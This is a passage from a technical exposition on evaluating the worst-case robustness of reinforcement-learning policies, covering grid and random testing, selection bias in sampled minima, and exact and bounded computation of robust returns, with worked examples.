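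The number of environments in a grid grows quickly with the number of parameters, since ten values for each of d parameters require 10^d environments. To halve the spacing, the evaluator needs 19 values per parameter, or 361 environments for two parameters, 6,859 for three and about 47 million for six. Testing only the extreme values requires fewer environments, but the 50-step corridor still has 2^50 such models, more than a quadrillion, and the interior of the set remains untested.

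In control engineering, Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) observe in *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* that gridding soon becomes intractable as parameters are added and can miss critical configurations between grid points. They also study uncertain parameters linked by constraints, which make some combinations inside the nominal ranges impossible. Such constraints weaken the main advantage of a grid, because if one cuts off a corner, the worst combination still possible may lie on a slanted or curved boundary where there may be no grid point.

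A grid can miss narrow failures even when only two parameters vary. Suppose a Walker policy trips when friction is within a band 0.1 wide, whatever the torso mass, and the band is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 4.0. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 environments but only ten friction values, about 0.43 apart, so it misses the band about 80% of the time. A hundred random environments have a hundred different friction values and miss the band only about 7% of the time.

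The grid does better, however, if the policy fails only when friction is in the lowest 5% of its range and mass is in the highest 5%. The grid always finds this failure because it tests that corner, while a hundred random environments miss it 78% of the time. Neither design is more reliable in general, so an evaluator who doesn't know where the failures are has reason to use both.

Evaluations that use the same grid also all miss a failure that lies between the grid points. If each evaluation used new random environments, at least some of them might reveal the failure.

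### Why falls make large gaps likely

Robots tend to fail abruptly. In many walking tasks, the robot earns reward at each step and the episode ends when it falls. A policy that earns three points per step collects 3,000 in a full episode of 1,000 steps, but only 300 if it falls after 100. Tanabe and colleagues use this in training by treating a short episode as a sign that its physical parameters were bad.

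A small change in the physics can determine whether a foot grips or slips, so the return can drop suddenly. Averaging over random starting positions turns this drop into a slope, which can still be very steep. If the expected return falls by 3,000 points as friction changes by 0.05, the slope is 60,000 points per unit of friction. A slope that steep would allow a drop of 13,000 points halfway between two values on the Walker grid, about 0.22 from either. This is more than the policy's entire return, so good results at both grid values would not rule out a complete loss of return between them.

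The convergence rates are little reassurance in such cases because they describe how the gap shrinks after samples start to land near the worst environment. Before then, the evaluator sees only the high returns outside the failure region, as with policy B.

A policy can also have several separate weak spots. Tanabe and colleagues' training method keeps several candidates for the worst parameters at once, because they warn that a policy trained against only one may become robust around that point and perform poorly elsewhere. On the pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the average measured worst-case return rose from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of roughly 90 to 130. The failures that remain after robust training probably lie mostly in parameter regions that training did not cover, and nothing ensures that a fixed set of test environments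 covers them either.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how rare such failures can be in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and a simulated car to drive without hitting a wall, then tested each agent on random starting poses or track shapes. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on. The median driving agent failed once in 1,000 episodes.

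These experiments varied the starting conditions and the tracks rather than a set of physical parameters, so we can't infer from them what share of frictions or masses would make a robot fall. A fall in one episode out of 110,000 would also barely change an expected return. But the probability of missing a failure is calculated the same way whether the evaluator samples poses or transition models, and missed failures affect rankings in the same way. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid policies by random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the test could not rank those 36 even though their true failure rates differed.

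## What does noise in the measured returns do to the minimum?

Real evaluations use between five and a few dozen episodes in each test environment, so the measured returns are noisy. Taking the lowest one introduces a selection bias, because it tends to pick an environment whose return was underestimated by chance. This bias is in addition to the coverage gap left by environments that weren't tested.

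### Why the lowest average is too low

Take a fixed list of K test environments, and let environment w be the one with the lowest true expected return, J_low. The evaluator doesn't know which one it is. In every evaluation,

R_min ≤ R_w,

because the minimum of a list is never above any of its members. The average R_w is an unbiased estimate of J_low, so taking expectations on both sides gives

E[R_min] ≤ J_low.

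The difference between the two sides is the selection bias. The argument doesn't need normally distributed returns or equal noise across environments. van Hasselt (2013) proves the same result for maxima in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, and flipping the signs gives the result for minima. He also shows that the bias is zero only if the truly worst environment always has the lowest measured average, and is positive otherwise.

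### How large the bias is

The bias is easiest to calculate when the policy has the same true return in all K environments. Suppose single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 500 and the evaluator runs 30 episodes per environment. Each average then has a standard error of 500/√30 ≈ 91 points. The lowest of K independent normal variables is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below their common mean for K = 10, 2.51 for K = 100 and 3.24 for K = 1,000. The lowest measured return is therefore biased downward by about 140, 229 and 296 points, respectively.

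| Episodes per environment | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 344 | 561 | 725 |
| 30 | 140 | 229 | 296 |
| 120 | 70 | 114 | 148 |

Halving the bias takes four times as many episodes. The bias also grows slowly with the number of environments K, roughly as the square root of ln K.

These figures assume that the averages are close to normally distributed, which is doubtful for a robot that occasionally falls. Suppose that, in every environment, a policy falls immediately and earns 0 in 2.9% of episodes and earns 3,000 in the rest. The standard deviation is again 500. With 30 episodes in each of 1,000 environments, the lowest-scoring environment has about five falls, compared with one in a typical environment. The expected minimum is then about 410 points below the true return, instead of the 296 calculated under the normal assumption.

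An evaluator can reduce the bias with little extra work by reusing the same starting states and random draws in every environment. An unlucky set of starting states then lowers all the averages together, which has less effect on their order. If each pair of averages has correlation ρ, the bias in the equal-returns case is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the bias from 229 points to 162.

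### Unequal returns shrink the bias, which penalizes flat policies

If one environment is much worse than the rest, noise rarely changes which one has the lowest measured return, and the bias nearly disappears. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for a closely related effect in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, a decision maker estimates the values of three options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good, that estimate exceeds the option's true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. The average excess falls to 0.54 standard errors when the true values are spaced one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

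Smith and Winkler measure the difference between the estimate and the true value of the option picked. Selection bias is the difference between the estimate and the true extreme, and it is smaller because the option picked is sometimes not the best one. In their example, the selection bias is about 0.22 standard errors when adjacent true values are one standard error apart, and 0.05 when they are two apart.

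Differences between the true returns reduce the bias, but with many environments it can still be sizeable. Suppose a policy's true returns in 100 environments are evenly spaced from 2,000 to 4,000. With a standard error of 91 points, the lowest measured return is on average about 78 points below the true minimum of 2,000, compared with 229 points if all the true returns were equal. With only five episodes per environment, the bias for the evenly spaced returns is about 280 points.

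This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose D is the policy just described and C is a policy that earns 2,100 in all 100 environments. If these environments make up the whole uncertainty set, C has the better robust return, 2,100 against 2,000. But with 30 episodes per environment, the expected sampled minimum is about 1,871 for C and 1,922 for D, so D looks better.

Robust training tends to produce policies like C. A method that keeps improving the return in the currently worst environment, while giving up some return elsewhere, brings the returns closer together. For example, on the Ant task with uncertain torso and leg masses, the grid mean exceeded the minimum by about 1,300 points for M2TD3 and 4,700 for domain randomization. Noise therefore probably makes the measured minimum understate the worst-case return more for robust methods than for the ordinary methods they are compared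 with, although the size of the effect depends on how noisy each policy's episodes are.

### The two errors don't cancel reliably

Selection bias and the coverage gap have opposite signs, but they cancel only if they are equal in size. In the ten-step corridor, the robot's true worst-case success rate is just under 20%. With unlimited episodes, the lowest rate among 1,000 random models is about 25%. With 30 episodes per model, each ending in success or failure, the lowest measured rate averages about 8%.

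Between those extremes, at roughly 160 episodes per model, the errors cancel on average. That number depends on how many models are tested. With 100 random models instead of 1,000, 160 episodes per model give an average minimum of about 23%, because the coverage gap is larger and the selection bias smaller. An evaluator would already have to know the true worst-case return to choose the right number of episodes.

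Minima from tests of different sizes are also not comparable. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 2,000 in every environment, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. Under the M2TD3 protocol, the expected minimum is 1,860 with one uncertain parameter, 1,771 with two and 1,704 with three. With five episodes in each of 1,000 environments, as in the RRLS experiments, the expected minimum would be 1,275 if the evaluator takes the minimum separately for each trained policy. A reader could easily conclude that the policy becomes fragile as more parameters vary, even though its expected return is the same in every environment.

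Differences in K can be corrected if the environments were drawn at random. To find out what the minimum would have been with k environments instead of K, the evaluator can average the minimum over every possible subset of k. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives the corresponding estimator for maxima and shows that it is unbiased, while a common alternative that draws the subsets with replacement is not. There is no need to list the subsets. If R₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest of the K averages, the result is a weighted sum in which R₍ⱼ₎ has weight

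C(K − j, k − 1) / C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Reducing 1,000 environments to 100 gives the lowest average a weight of 10%. Two evaluations adjusted in this way are comparable if they also used the same distribution of environments and the same number of episodes in each. The adjusted number is still a sampled minimum, with both of its errors.

### Why no formula removes the bias

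An evaluator can only partly correct the bias by estimating it and adding it back. Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, credit Blumenthal and Cohen with proving in 1968 that no unbiased estimator exists for the minimum of two independent normal means. Van Hasselt cites a 1985 extension of this result by Dhariyal and colleagues to any number of means and many other distributions.

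The reason is that the graph of the minimum has a corner. Suppose one environment has a true return of 2,000 and the true return of a second rises from 1,500 to 2,500. J_low rises with it up to 2,000 and then stays flat. With normal noise, a small change in a true return changes the probabilities of the possible measurements only slightly, so the expected value of any estimator calculated from the measured returns is a smooth function of the true returns. A smooth curve cannot match one with a corner everywhere, so the estimator must be wrong on average for some true returns.

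Approximate corrections can reduce the bias, but they can also increase the variance. Hirano and Porter cite a 1989 theorem by Doss and Sethuraman that if no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias shrinks to zero everywhere has a variance that grows without limit everywhere. Reducing the bias too far therefore replaces a predictable error with a large random one. Blumenthal and Cohen's *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means* (1968) compares five estimators on both bias and mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

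Bayesian estimates of the minimum can also be too low. In an example from van Hasselt, two success rates are both truly 50%, and each is estimated from two trials. Translated to minima, a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior averages 34%, while the plain minimum averages 31%. (Van Hasselt's figures imply 34.4% for the plain minimum, which would make it slightly better than the Bayesian estimate, but listing all the outcomes gives 31%.) The Bayesian estimate is low because the prior treats the two rates as unrelated, which makes a low minimum likely before any trials are run. A prior under which the environments have similar returns would do better here but worse for a policy with one bad environment.

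In the published version of their paper, Hirano and Porter (2012) extend the impossibility result to estimators that are only approximately unbiased in large samples, and point to one-sided criteria as an alternative. For a robustness test, that suggests looking for an estimate that is rarely too low, or rarely too high, instead of one that is right on average.

### Why the usual error bars don't help

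Papers often report a standard error over training runs next to the minimum, but it doesn't measure the bias that noise causes. Suppose ten runs each produce a policy whose true mean return is 2,000 in all of 1,000 environments, and the evaluator runs 30 episodes in each environment. The ten minima average about 1,704 with a standard deviation of only about 32, so the paper would report roughly 1,704 ± 10, although the true minimum is 2,000. More training runs would shrink the error bar without moving the estimate toward 2,000.

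The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the lowest environment's average, 1.96 standard errors on either side, fails for a different reason. It is meant for an environment chosen in advance, not for the one that came out lowest. When 100 environments have equal true returns, the interval contains the true value only about 8% of the time.

The bootstrap, a popular way to get error bars for complicated statistics, resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the statistic each time. One version applied to a robustness test resamples the K environment averages and takes the minimum of each resample. A resample includes the lowest average at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as K grows. The lecture notes *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* use this to prove that the method fails for a sample extreme. If the true distribution is continuous,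 a fresh sample would almost never have exactly the same minimum, whereas most bootstrap resamples do.

The blog post *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017) notes that the second-lowest average is the minimum in another 23% of resamples. No resample gives a value below the observed minimum, so the bootstrap cannot represent an environment worse than those tested. If there were no noise and the tests had missed the worst environment, the entire interval would lie above the robust return.

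Resampling the episodes within each environment avoids that failure and measures the noise in the averages, which is more relevant. But Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, prove that the standard bootstrap gives the right distribution in large samples only if the statistic is a differentiable function of the means. One of their examples is the larger of two means, which isn't differentiable where the two are equal. The minimum has the same problem where environments tie for last place, so the bootstrap works in large samples if one environment is clearly the worst and fails if several tie. Fang and Santos correct the bootstrap by separately estimating how the statistic responds to small changes in the means. Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, propose another method for randomized experiments, whose intervals are valid in large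 samples and don't require the sensitive tuning that resampling methods do. Both methods address noise in a given list of means but not the coverage gap.

Reinforcement learning offers some direct evidence that a worst case over environments is harder to estimate precisely. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 environments about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the truth. They drew many small experiments from these data. With 100 training seeds and scores mostly between 0 and 1, the average bootstrap interval was 0.150 wide when every environment counted equally and 0.183 wide when an adversary chose the weights. They recommend at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment before trusting such intervals. Their adversary also chose the baselines for normalizing scores,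 so the comparison is only a rough analogue of a robustness test.

### Measuring the worst environment again

The simplest remedy is to use separate episodes to choose the environment and to estimate its return. The evaluator picks the environment with the lowest average in one batch of episodes, then runs a fresh batch in that environment and reports only the fresh average.

The luck that made the environment look bad in the first batch has no influence on the second, provided that the evaluator uses new random seeds. The fresh average is thus an unbiased estimate of the chosen environment's true return. That return cannot be below J_low, so

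J_rob ≤ J_low ≤ J(chosen environment).

Any upper confidence limit for the chosen environment is therefore also a valid upper confidence limit for the robust return. With m fresh episodes, an average of R′ and a standard deviation of s between episodes, the approximate 95% limit is

R′ + 1.645 s/√m.

For a policy that earns 2,000 in each of 100 environments, the minimum from a first batch of 30 episodes per environment is about 1,771 on average. Running 1,000 fresh episodes in the chosen environment would give about 2,000, with an upper limit about 26 points higher, and would add only a third to the first batch's 3,000 episodes. The first batch can be small because the limit is valid however the evaluator found the environment, though a poor choice makes it looser.

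The fresh average is also biased, but upward, because noise in the first batch can lead to choosing an environment that is better than the worst one on the list. For policy D, whose returns run from 2,000 to 4,000, the chosen environment's true return is about 40 points above J_low on average, while the original minimum is 78 points below it on average. Van Hasselt proves that choosing on one sample and measuring on another always produces a bias in this direction, unless there is no chance of a wrong choice. If all the true returns are equal, every choice is correct and the fresh average is unbiased, whereas the plain minimum has its largest bias.

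Neither method is always more accurate. In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 300,000 visitors are divided equally among online advertisements with true click rates between 2% and 5%, and the task is to estimate the highest rate. The plain maximum was the most accurate method tested with 30 advertisements but the least accurate with 3,000, because each advertisement then had only 100 visitors and the noise was large compared with the true differences. For a robustness claim, the direction of the error can matter more than its size, because an evaluator who wants to show that a policy fails needs a number that noise cannot have pushed down.

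Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two stages for a different purpose. They try every setting of an algorithm in a few training runs, then pick the best and run it many more times, for example 100. To show what happens when researchers pick and measure with only a few runs, they simulated 10,000 papers that each tuned four algorithms and ranked them. On Acrobot, a small task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing up, 47% of the papers reported a wrong order with three runs per setting, 22% with 30 runs and 1% with 100 runs.

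The remedy leaves some selection bias if the evaluator selects again after the second batch, for example by re-measuring the five lowest environments and reporting the lowest fresh average. This bias is usually much smaller than the original. To keep an overall confidence of 95%, the evaluator can calculate a 99% upper limit for each of the five environments and report the lowest limit.

An upper limit on the robust return can only show that a policy is not robust. A policy with a fresh average of 2,000 could still have a robust return of zero because of an environment that was never on the list.

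### Giving more episodes to the environments that matter

Fresh episodes give an upper limit, but some evaluators also want a lower limit, at least for the lowest return on their list. The same problem arises in finance, where a bank may measure risk as the highest expected loss under any of several probability models. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios*, a 2007 paper by Lesnevski, Nelson and Staum, points out that the bank needs to know the size of that loss, not which model produces it.

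An earlier paper by the same three researchers explains how to build such an interval. For 100 environments with normal averages and equal, known standard errors, a 95% interval for J_low runs from 1.96 standard errors below R_min to 3.48 above it. The lower end is at the usual distance because R_min can be too high only if the truly worst environment's average is too high. The upper end is further away because any of the 100 averages could be too low. With a standard error of 91 and a minimum of 1,771, the interval is about 1,590 to 2,090. It contains the correct value of 2,000, but it is 500 points wide. Narrowing it to 100 points would take about 750 episodes in each environment, or 75,000 in all.

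Most of those episodes would go to environments that are obviously not the worst. In that earlier paper, *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures*, Lesnevski, Nelson and Staum (2004) avoid this waste by working in stages. They start with a small sample from every model, drop the models that are clearly not the extreme one, sample the rest more heavily and repeat. They allow for the chance of dropping the wrong model, so the final confidence interval keeps its stated level. In a test with 64 models of the prices of three securities, the method needed between 4.5 and 43 times fewer samples than an older procedure without screening. The reduction was largest when they required the most precision.

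A policy with nearly equal returns in every environment would benefit much less, because few environments could be dropped. The guarantee also assumes that average returns are approximately normal, and rare falls can make this false when the first-stage samples are small.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the worst return is above some threshold. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, work out the fewest episodes this can take. If any environment's return is below the threshold, it is best to run almost all the episodes in the worst environment. If none is, every environment needs enough episodes to show that its return is above the threshold, and those closest to the threshold need the most.

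For normal returns with a known standard deviation σ, an environment whose true return is a distance D from the threshold contributes 2σ²/D² to the bound. At a 5% error rate, the expected number of episodes is at least 2.65 times the worst environment's contribution if that environment is below the threshold, and at least 2.65 times the sum of all the contributions if none is. With σ = 500 and a threshold of 1,500, confirming that an environment with a return of 1,300 is below the threshold takes at least 33 episodes on average, even if the tester already knows which environment to test. Confirming that 100 environments with returns of 1,700 are all above the threshold takes at least 3,300, although each is the same distance from it.

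An evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies. Kaufmann and colleagues address this with Murphy Sampling, which uses the episodes so far to maintain a probability distribution for each environment's true return. Before each new episode, it draws a set of returns from these distributions, assuming that at least one is below the threshold, and tests the environment with the lowest drawn return. They prove that the share of episodes given to each environment approaches the ideal share in both cases. In their simulations with five and ten environments, Murphy Sampling matched or beat a rule that always tests the environment with the lowest lower confidence limit.

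They also derive an upper confidence limit for the lowest mean that pools the episodes from several environments with low measured returns, which can be much tighter than a limit based on any one of them. The pooled limit stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops, whereas ordinary confidence limits are unreliable if the evaluator keeps adding episodes until the result looks convincing.

The optimality results apply in the limit of very high confidence. Kaufmann and colleagues do not establish which procedure is best at the moderate confidence levels most experiments use. Their tests made no errors, which suggests that the stopping rules require more episodes than necessary. The theory also assumes one-parameter distributions, such as normal returns with a known variance. This assumption suits success rates better than the returns of a robot that sometimes falls. All of these methods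 use a list of environments fixed before the first episode, so even a perfect procedure can find only J_low.

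## When can the worst case be computed or bounded?

Measuring returns in a list of test environments can only give upper limits on the robust return, J_rob, even if the measurements are precise. For some uncertainty sets, the evaluator can instead calculate J_rob exactly or prove a lower limit on it. Both require knowledge that episodes alone don't provide, such as the transition probabilities or a limit on how fast the return can change.

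### Exact evaluation with a rectangular set

The exact method needs finitely many states and a known, rectangular uncertainty set, so that an imaginary adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state independently. Write v(s) for the policy's lowest expected return when it starts in state s. These values satisfy

v(s) = r(s) + γ · min over p in U_s of Σ p(s′) v(s′),

where r(s) is the policy's expected reward in s, U_s contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may use there, and the sum runs over the next states s′.

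Since v appears on both sides of the equation, the evaluator starts with a guess, puts it into the right-hand side to get new values, and repeats. Grand-Clément proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because the formula multiplies next-state values by γ.

Take a robot that is steady, wobbling or fallen. It earns 1 point per step while upright and nothing after a fall, which is permanent, and γ = 0.9. Under the nominal model, a steady robot stays steady with probability 0.9 and starts to wobble with probability 0.1. A wobbling robot recovers with probability 0.6, keeps wobbling with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.2. While the robot is upright, the adversary may replace a share δ = 0.1 of these probabilities with any distribution it likes. This is a contamination set, for which Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation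 for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give the inner minimum as

(1 − δ) · (nominal average of v) + δ · (lowest v).

Starting from v = 0 everywhere, the first pass gives 1 for both upright states and 0 for the fallen one. In the second pass, the nominal average for a wobbling robot is 0.6 · 1 + 0.2 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8. The adversary puts its share on the fallen state, which lowers the average to 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.72. The new value is 1 + 0.9 · 0.72 = 1.648, and the same calculation gives 1.81 for a steady robot.

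With further passes, the values converge to 4.90 for steady and 4.03 for wobbling, compared with 8.49 and 6.81 under the nominal model. After 59 passes, both are guaranteed to be within 0.01 of these limits. Starting from zero makes every intermediate result a valid lower bound, so the evaluator can safely stop early. This holds because no reward is negative, so zero cannot be above the true values, and no later pass can overshoot them.

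The minimizing distributions from the final pass form a worst-case transition model, and Grand-Clément shows that a single model can be the worst for every starting state.

A simulated Walker doesn't meet the conditions because its positions and speeds vary continuously, so no table can hold v for all of them. A neural network can approximate v, but the result has no guarantee unless someone can bound the network's error.

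### What the worst transitions look like

Different rectangular sets change only the inner minimum. To compare them, suppose the next-state values are 5 for steady, 4 for wobbling and 0 for fallen. The table shows the worst distribution for a wobbling robot under four kinds of set. (The sizes of the sets are not equivalent, so the rows don't show which kind is the most pessimistic.)

| Uncertainty set | Steady | Wobbling | Fallen | Average next value |
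|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nominal model only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| Contamination with δ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.42 |
| Total variation: at most 0.1 of the probability moves | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most 0.099 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 2.87 |
| No probability more than doubles or halves | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.70 |

With total variation, the adversary moves probability from the best next state to the worst. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for the closely related L1 sets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the problem size.

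For KL sets, Wang and colleagues prove in their paper on EWoK that the worst model multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential factor:

worst(s′) = nominal(s′) · exp(−(v(s′) − ω)/κ).

States with values below the threshold ω become more likely and those above it less likely. The temperature κ controls the strength of this tilt. Two conditions determine ω and κ: the probabilities must add up to 1, and the divergence must equal the radius of the set. In the table's example, κ is 5 and ω is 3.36, so the chance of a fall rises from 20% to 39%, while wobbling, which has a value of 4, becomes slightly less likely.

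The v in this formula is the robust value, which depends on the worst model. Wang and colleagues resolve this circularity by calculating the policy's ordinary values under the current model, tilting the nominal model by those values, and repeating. Each round again multiplies the error by at most γ. Their training method only approximates this calculation because it uses a learned value function, a small sample of next states and the same κ in every state, although the κ that matches a given radius varies from state to state. The return under the resulting model may therefore differ from J_rob.

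Tilting also cannot create new outcomes. A steady robot never falls directly under the nominal model, so it never falls directly under any model in the KL set, but it can under some models in the contamination set. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action has only one possible next state, so a KL set of any finite radius contains only the nominal model. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the states or actions in some of their experiments, which creates several possible next states for tilting to reweight.

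### Why shared parameters make evaluation hard

The step-by-step calculation fails for Walker even if we ignore its continuous states. Choosing the minimum separately at each state could combine low friction at push-off with high friction at landing, which no single model in the set allows.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) prove that computing a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that their theorem covers sets that are defined by linear constraints and are not rectangular in any standard sense. The proof links policy evaluation to integer feasibility, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

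Grand-Clément presents a proof that computing the worst case can be NP-hard. The states are points in a network, and only the starting point gives a reward. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities to keep the process away from that point for as long as possible. The probabilities of leaving each point must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it, which ties the choices at different states together. The return reaches a certain minimum only if the network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is at least as hard.

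According to *Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, even approximating the worst case is NP-hard in general. But the paper gives a polynomial-time method for uncertainty sets bounded by an Lp norm (Euclidean distance is one example). The 2025 preprint *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* also shows that the general hardness result doesn't apply to these sets.

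NP-hardness describes how the work grows over a whole class of problems, so a particular set with two parameters may still be easy.

### Finite lists, mixtures and corners

If the uncertainty set is a finite list, such as the twelve robot arms that a factory owns, the evaluator can test every member. The coverage gap is then zero, and the only remaining error is noise. This works only if the list is the whole set rather than a sample of it.

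Testing such a list also covers every mixture of its members, provided that each episode uses a single environment from start to finish. If environment k occurs with probability q_k, the expected return is

q₁ J(P₁) + … + q_K J(P_K).

The expected return on a mixture of environments is a weighted average of the returns in each, so it cannot be lower than the return in the worst single environment. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove the corresponding result for regression, that a predictor's largest error over all mixtures of the training distributions equals its largest error on a single training distribution.

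The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so mixing two models at every step is different from choosing one before each episode. A two-state example from Grand-Clément can be pictured as two rooms. A robot starts in room 1 and earns 1 point whenever it stays where it is. Model A always sends it to room 1, and model B to room 2. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 under A and 9 under B. If a coin toss selects A or B before each episode, the expected return is 9.5. If a coin toss selects the next room at every step, the robot stays where it is half the time, and the expected return is 5.

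This example also shows when testing the extremes is not enough. Let λ be the probability that the next room is room 1, whichever room the robot is in. The return is

J(λ) = 18λ² − 17λ + 9,

which is 9 at λ = 0 and 10 at λ = 1 but only 4.99 at its minimum, near λ = 0.47.

Testing every combination of the parameters' extreme values is enough if the return is monotone in each parameter, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. From any environment, the evaluator can move each parameter in turn to one of its limits without raising the return. The result is a corner, an environment with every parameter at a limit, whose return is no higher than the starting environment's, so some corner must be a worst case. With d parameters, there are 2^d corners to test. If the harmful direction of every parameter is known and doesn't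 depend on the others, as in the slippery corridor, one environment is enough.

Computer scientists have studied these conditions in parametric Markov chains, whose transition probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) considers the probability of reaching a target state. If each parameter affects only one state and acts monotonically there, only its lowest and highest values need checking. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) notes that parameters often act monotonically, since more reliable components usually make a system more reliable, and that checking a whole range then takes much less computation.

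*Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) shows that deciding whether a chain is monotonic is in general as hard as the synthesis problem that monotonicity would simplify. For a simulated robot, there may be no formulas to analyze. Returns that fall steadily along a grid suggest monotonicity but don't prove it.

### A lower bound from a grid

A limit on the slope of the return gives a lower bound even if the return isn't monotone. Suppose the evaluator knows a Lipschitz constant L such that

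|J(x) − J(y)| ≤ L · max |xᵢ − yᵢ|

for any two environments with parameters x and y. Take a grid with spacing h that includes both limits of every parameter. Each environment in the set is then within h/2 of some grid point in every parameter, so its return is at most L·h/2 lower than the return there. It follows that

J_low − L·h/2 ≤ J_rob ≤ J_low.

In the two-room example, the steepest slope is 19, so L = 19. With 11 grid values of λ, J_low is 5.00 and the lower bound is 4.05; with 101 values, they are 4.99 and 4.89.

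When the returns are noisy, the evaluator subtracts L·h/2 from a lower confidence limit for J_low instead. If the average returns are normally distributed with equal, known standard errors, R_min minus 1.645 standard errors is a valid 95% lower confidence limit for J_low, however many environments there are.

A tight bound requires a large grid. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and L is 3,000. Reducing L·h/2 to 100 points of return then requires 16 values per parameter, or about 17 million environments for six parameters.

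A valid L is harder to find. The steepest slope between tested points may be too small, because the return could drop more steeply somewhere between them. For any policy, if rewards lie between 0 and R, and replacing one model with another moves at most a share τ of the next-state probability at any state, the return changes by at most γRτ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and R = 3, that limit is 29,700τ. Since no return can exceed 300 with these rewards, the limit is useless once τ is above about 1%. In a deterministic simulator, τ is 1 if a parameter change alters any next state.

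Falls can also make the bound impractical or impossible to compute. The earlier example of a fall had a slope of 60,000 points per unit of friction. At that slope, reducing L·h/2 to 100 points over Walker's friction range would take 1,171 friction values. If a second parameter needed as many values, the grid would contain about 1.4 million environments. If the expected return jumps at some friction value, no finite L exists and the method gives no bound.

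### A lower bound from a larger set

Adding models to an uncertainty set can lower its worst case but never raise it. An evaluator with a non-rectangular set U can therefore calculate the exact worst case of a larger rectangular set and use it as a lower bound on the original set's worst case. The smallest such rectangular set contains every model formed by taking each state's next-state distribution from any model in U, with the choice made independently at each state.

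Grand-Clément shows that this bound is also the exact worst case when the transition probabilities can vary over time and an adversary sees the current state before choosing them. An engineer who expects friction to change during an episode may therefore want to use this number as the worst case rather than only as a bound.

This bound on the static worst case can be very loose. In the two-room example, the adversary can now choose λ = 0 in room 1 and λ = 1 in room 2. The robot then changes rooms at every step and earns nothing, so the bound is 0, while the true worst case is 4.99.

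The bound is exact under some conditions. Suppose each next-state distribution is a mixture, with fixed weights, of a few distributions that the adversary picks independently, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément proves that enlarging the set then leaves the worst case unchanged. In every state, the adversary does best by giving each component the lowest possible average next-state value, so it gains nothing from choosing differently at different states. The two-room set has this structure, with a single component, but its rewards depend on the next room, so the adversary prefers room 2 when the robot is in room 1 and room 1 when the robot is in room 2.

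The evaluator can tighten a loose bound by dividing the parameter range into pieces. Within each piece, every state gets its own copy of the parameter, restricted to that piece. The lowest bound over the pieces is a bound for the whole range. This is the idea behind parameter lifting, which *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) applies to parametric Markov chains. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) points out that the error shrinks as the gap between the extreme transition probabilities narrows. Smaller pieces therefore give tighter bounds.

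For the two rooms, dividing the range of λ into two equal pieces raises the bound from 0 to 3.10. Ten pieces give 4.50, and a hundred give 4.94. A test at λ = 0.5 shows that the worst case is at most 5.00. Only three of the ten pieces have bounds below that, so the worst case must be in one of them, and the evaluator needs to refine only those three.

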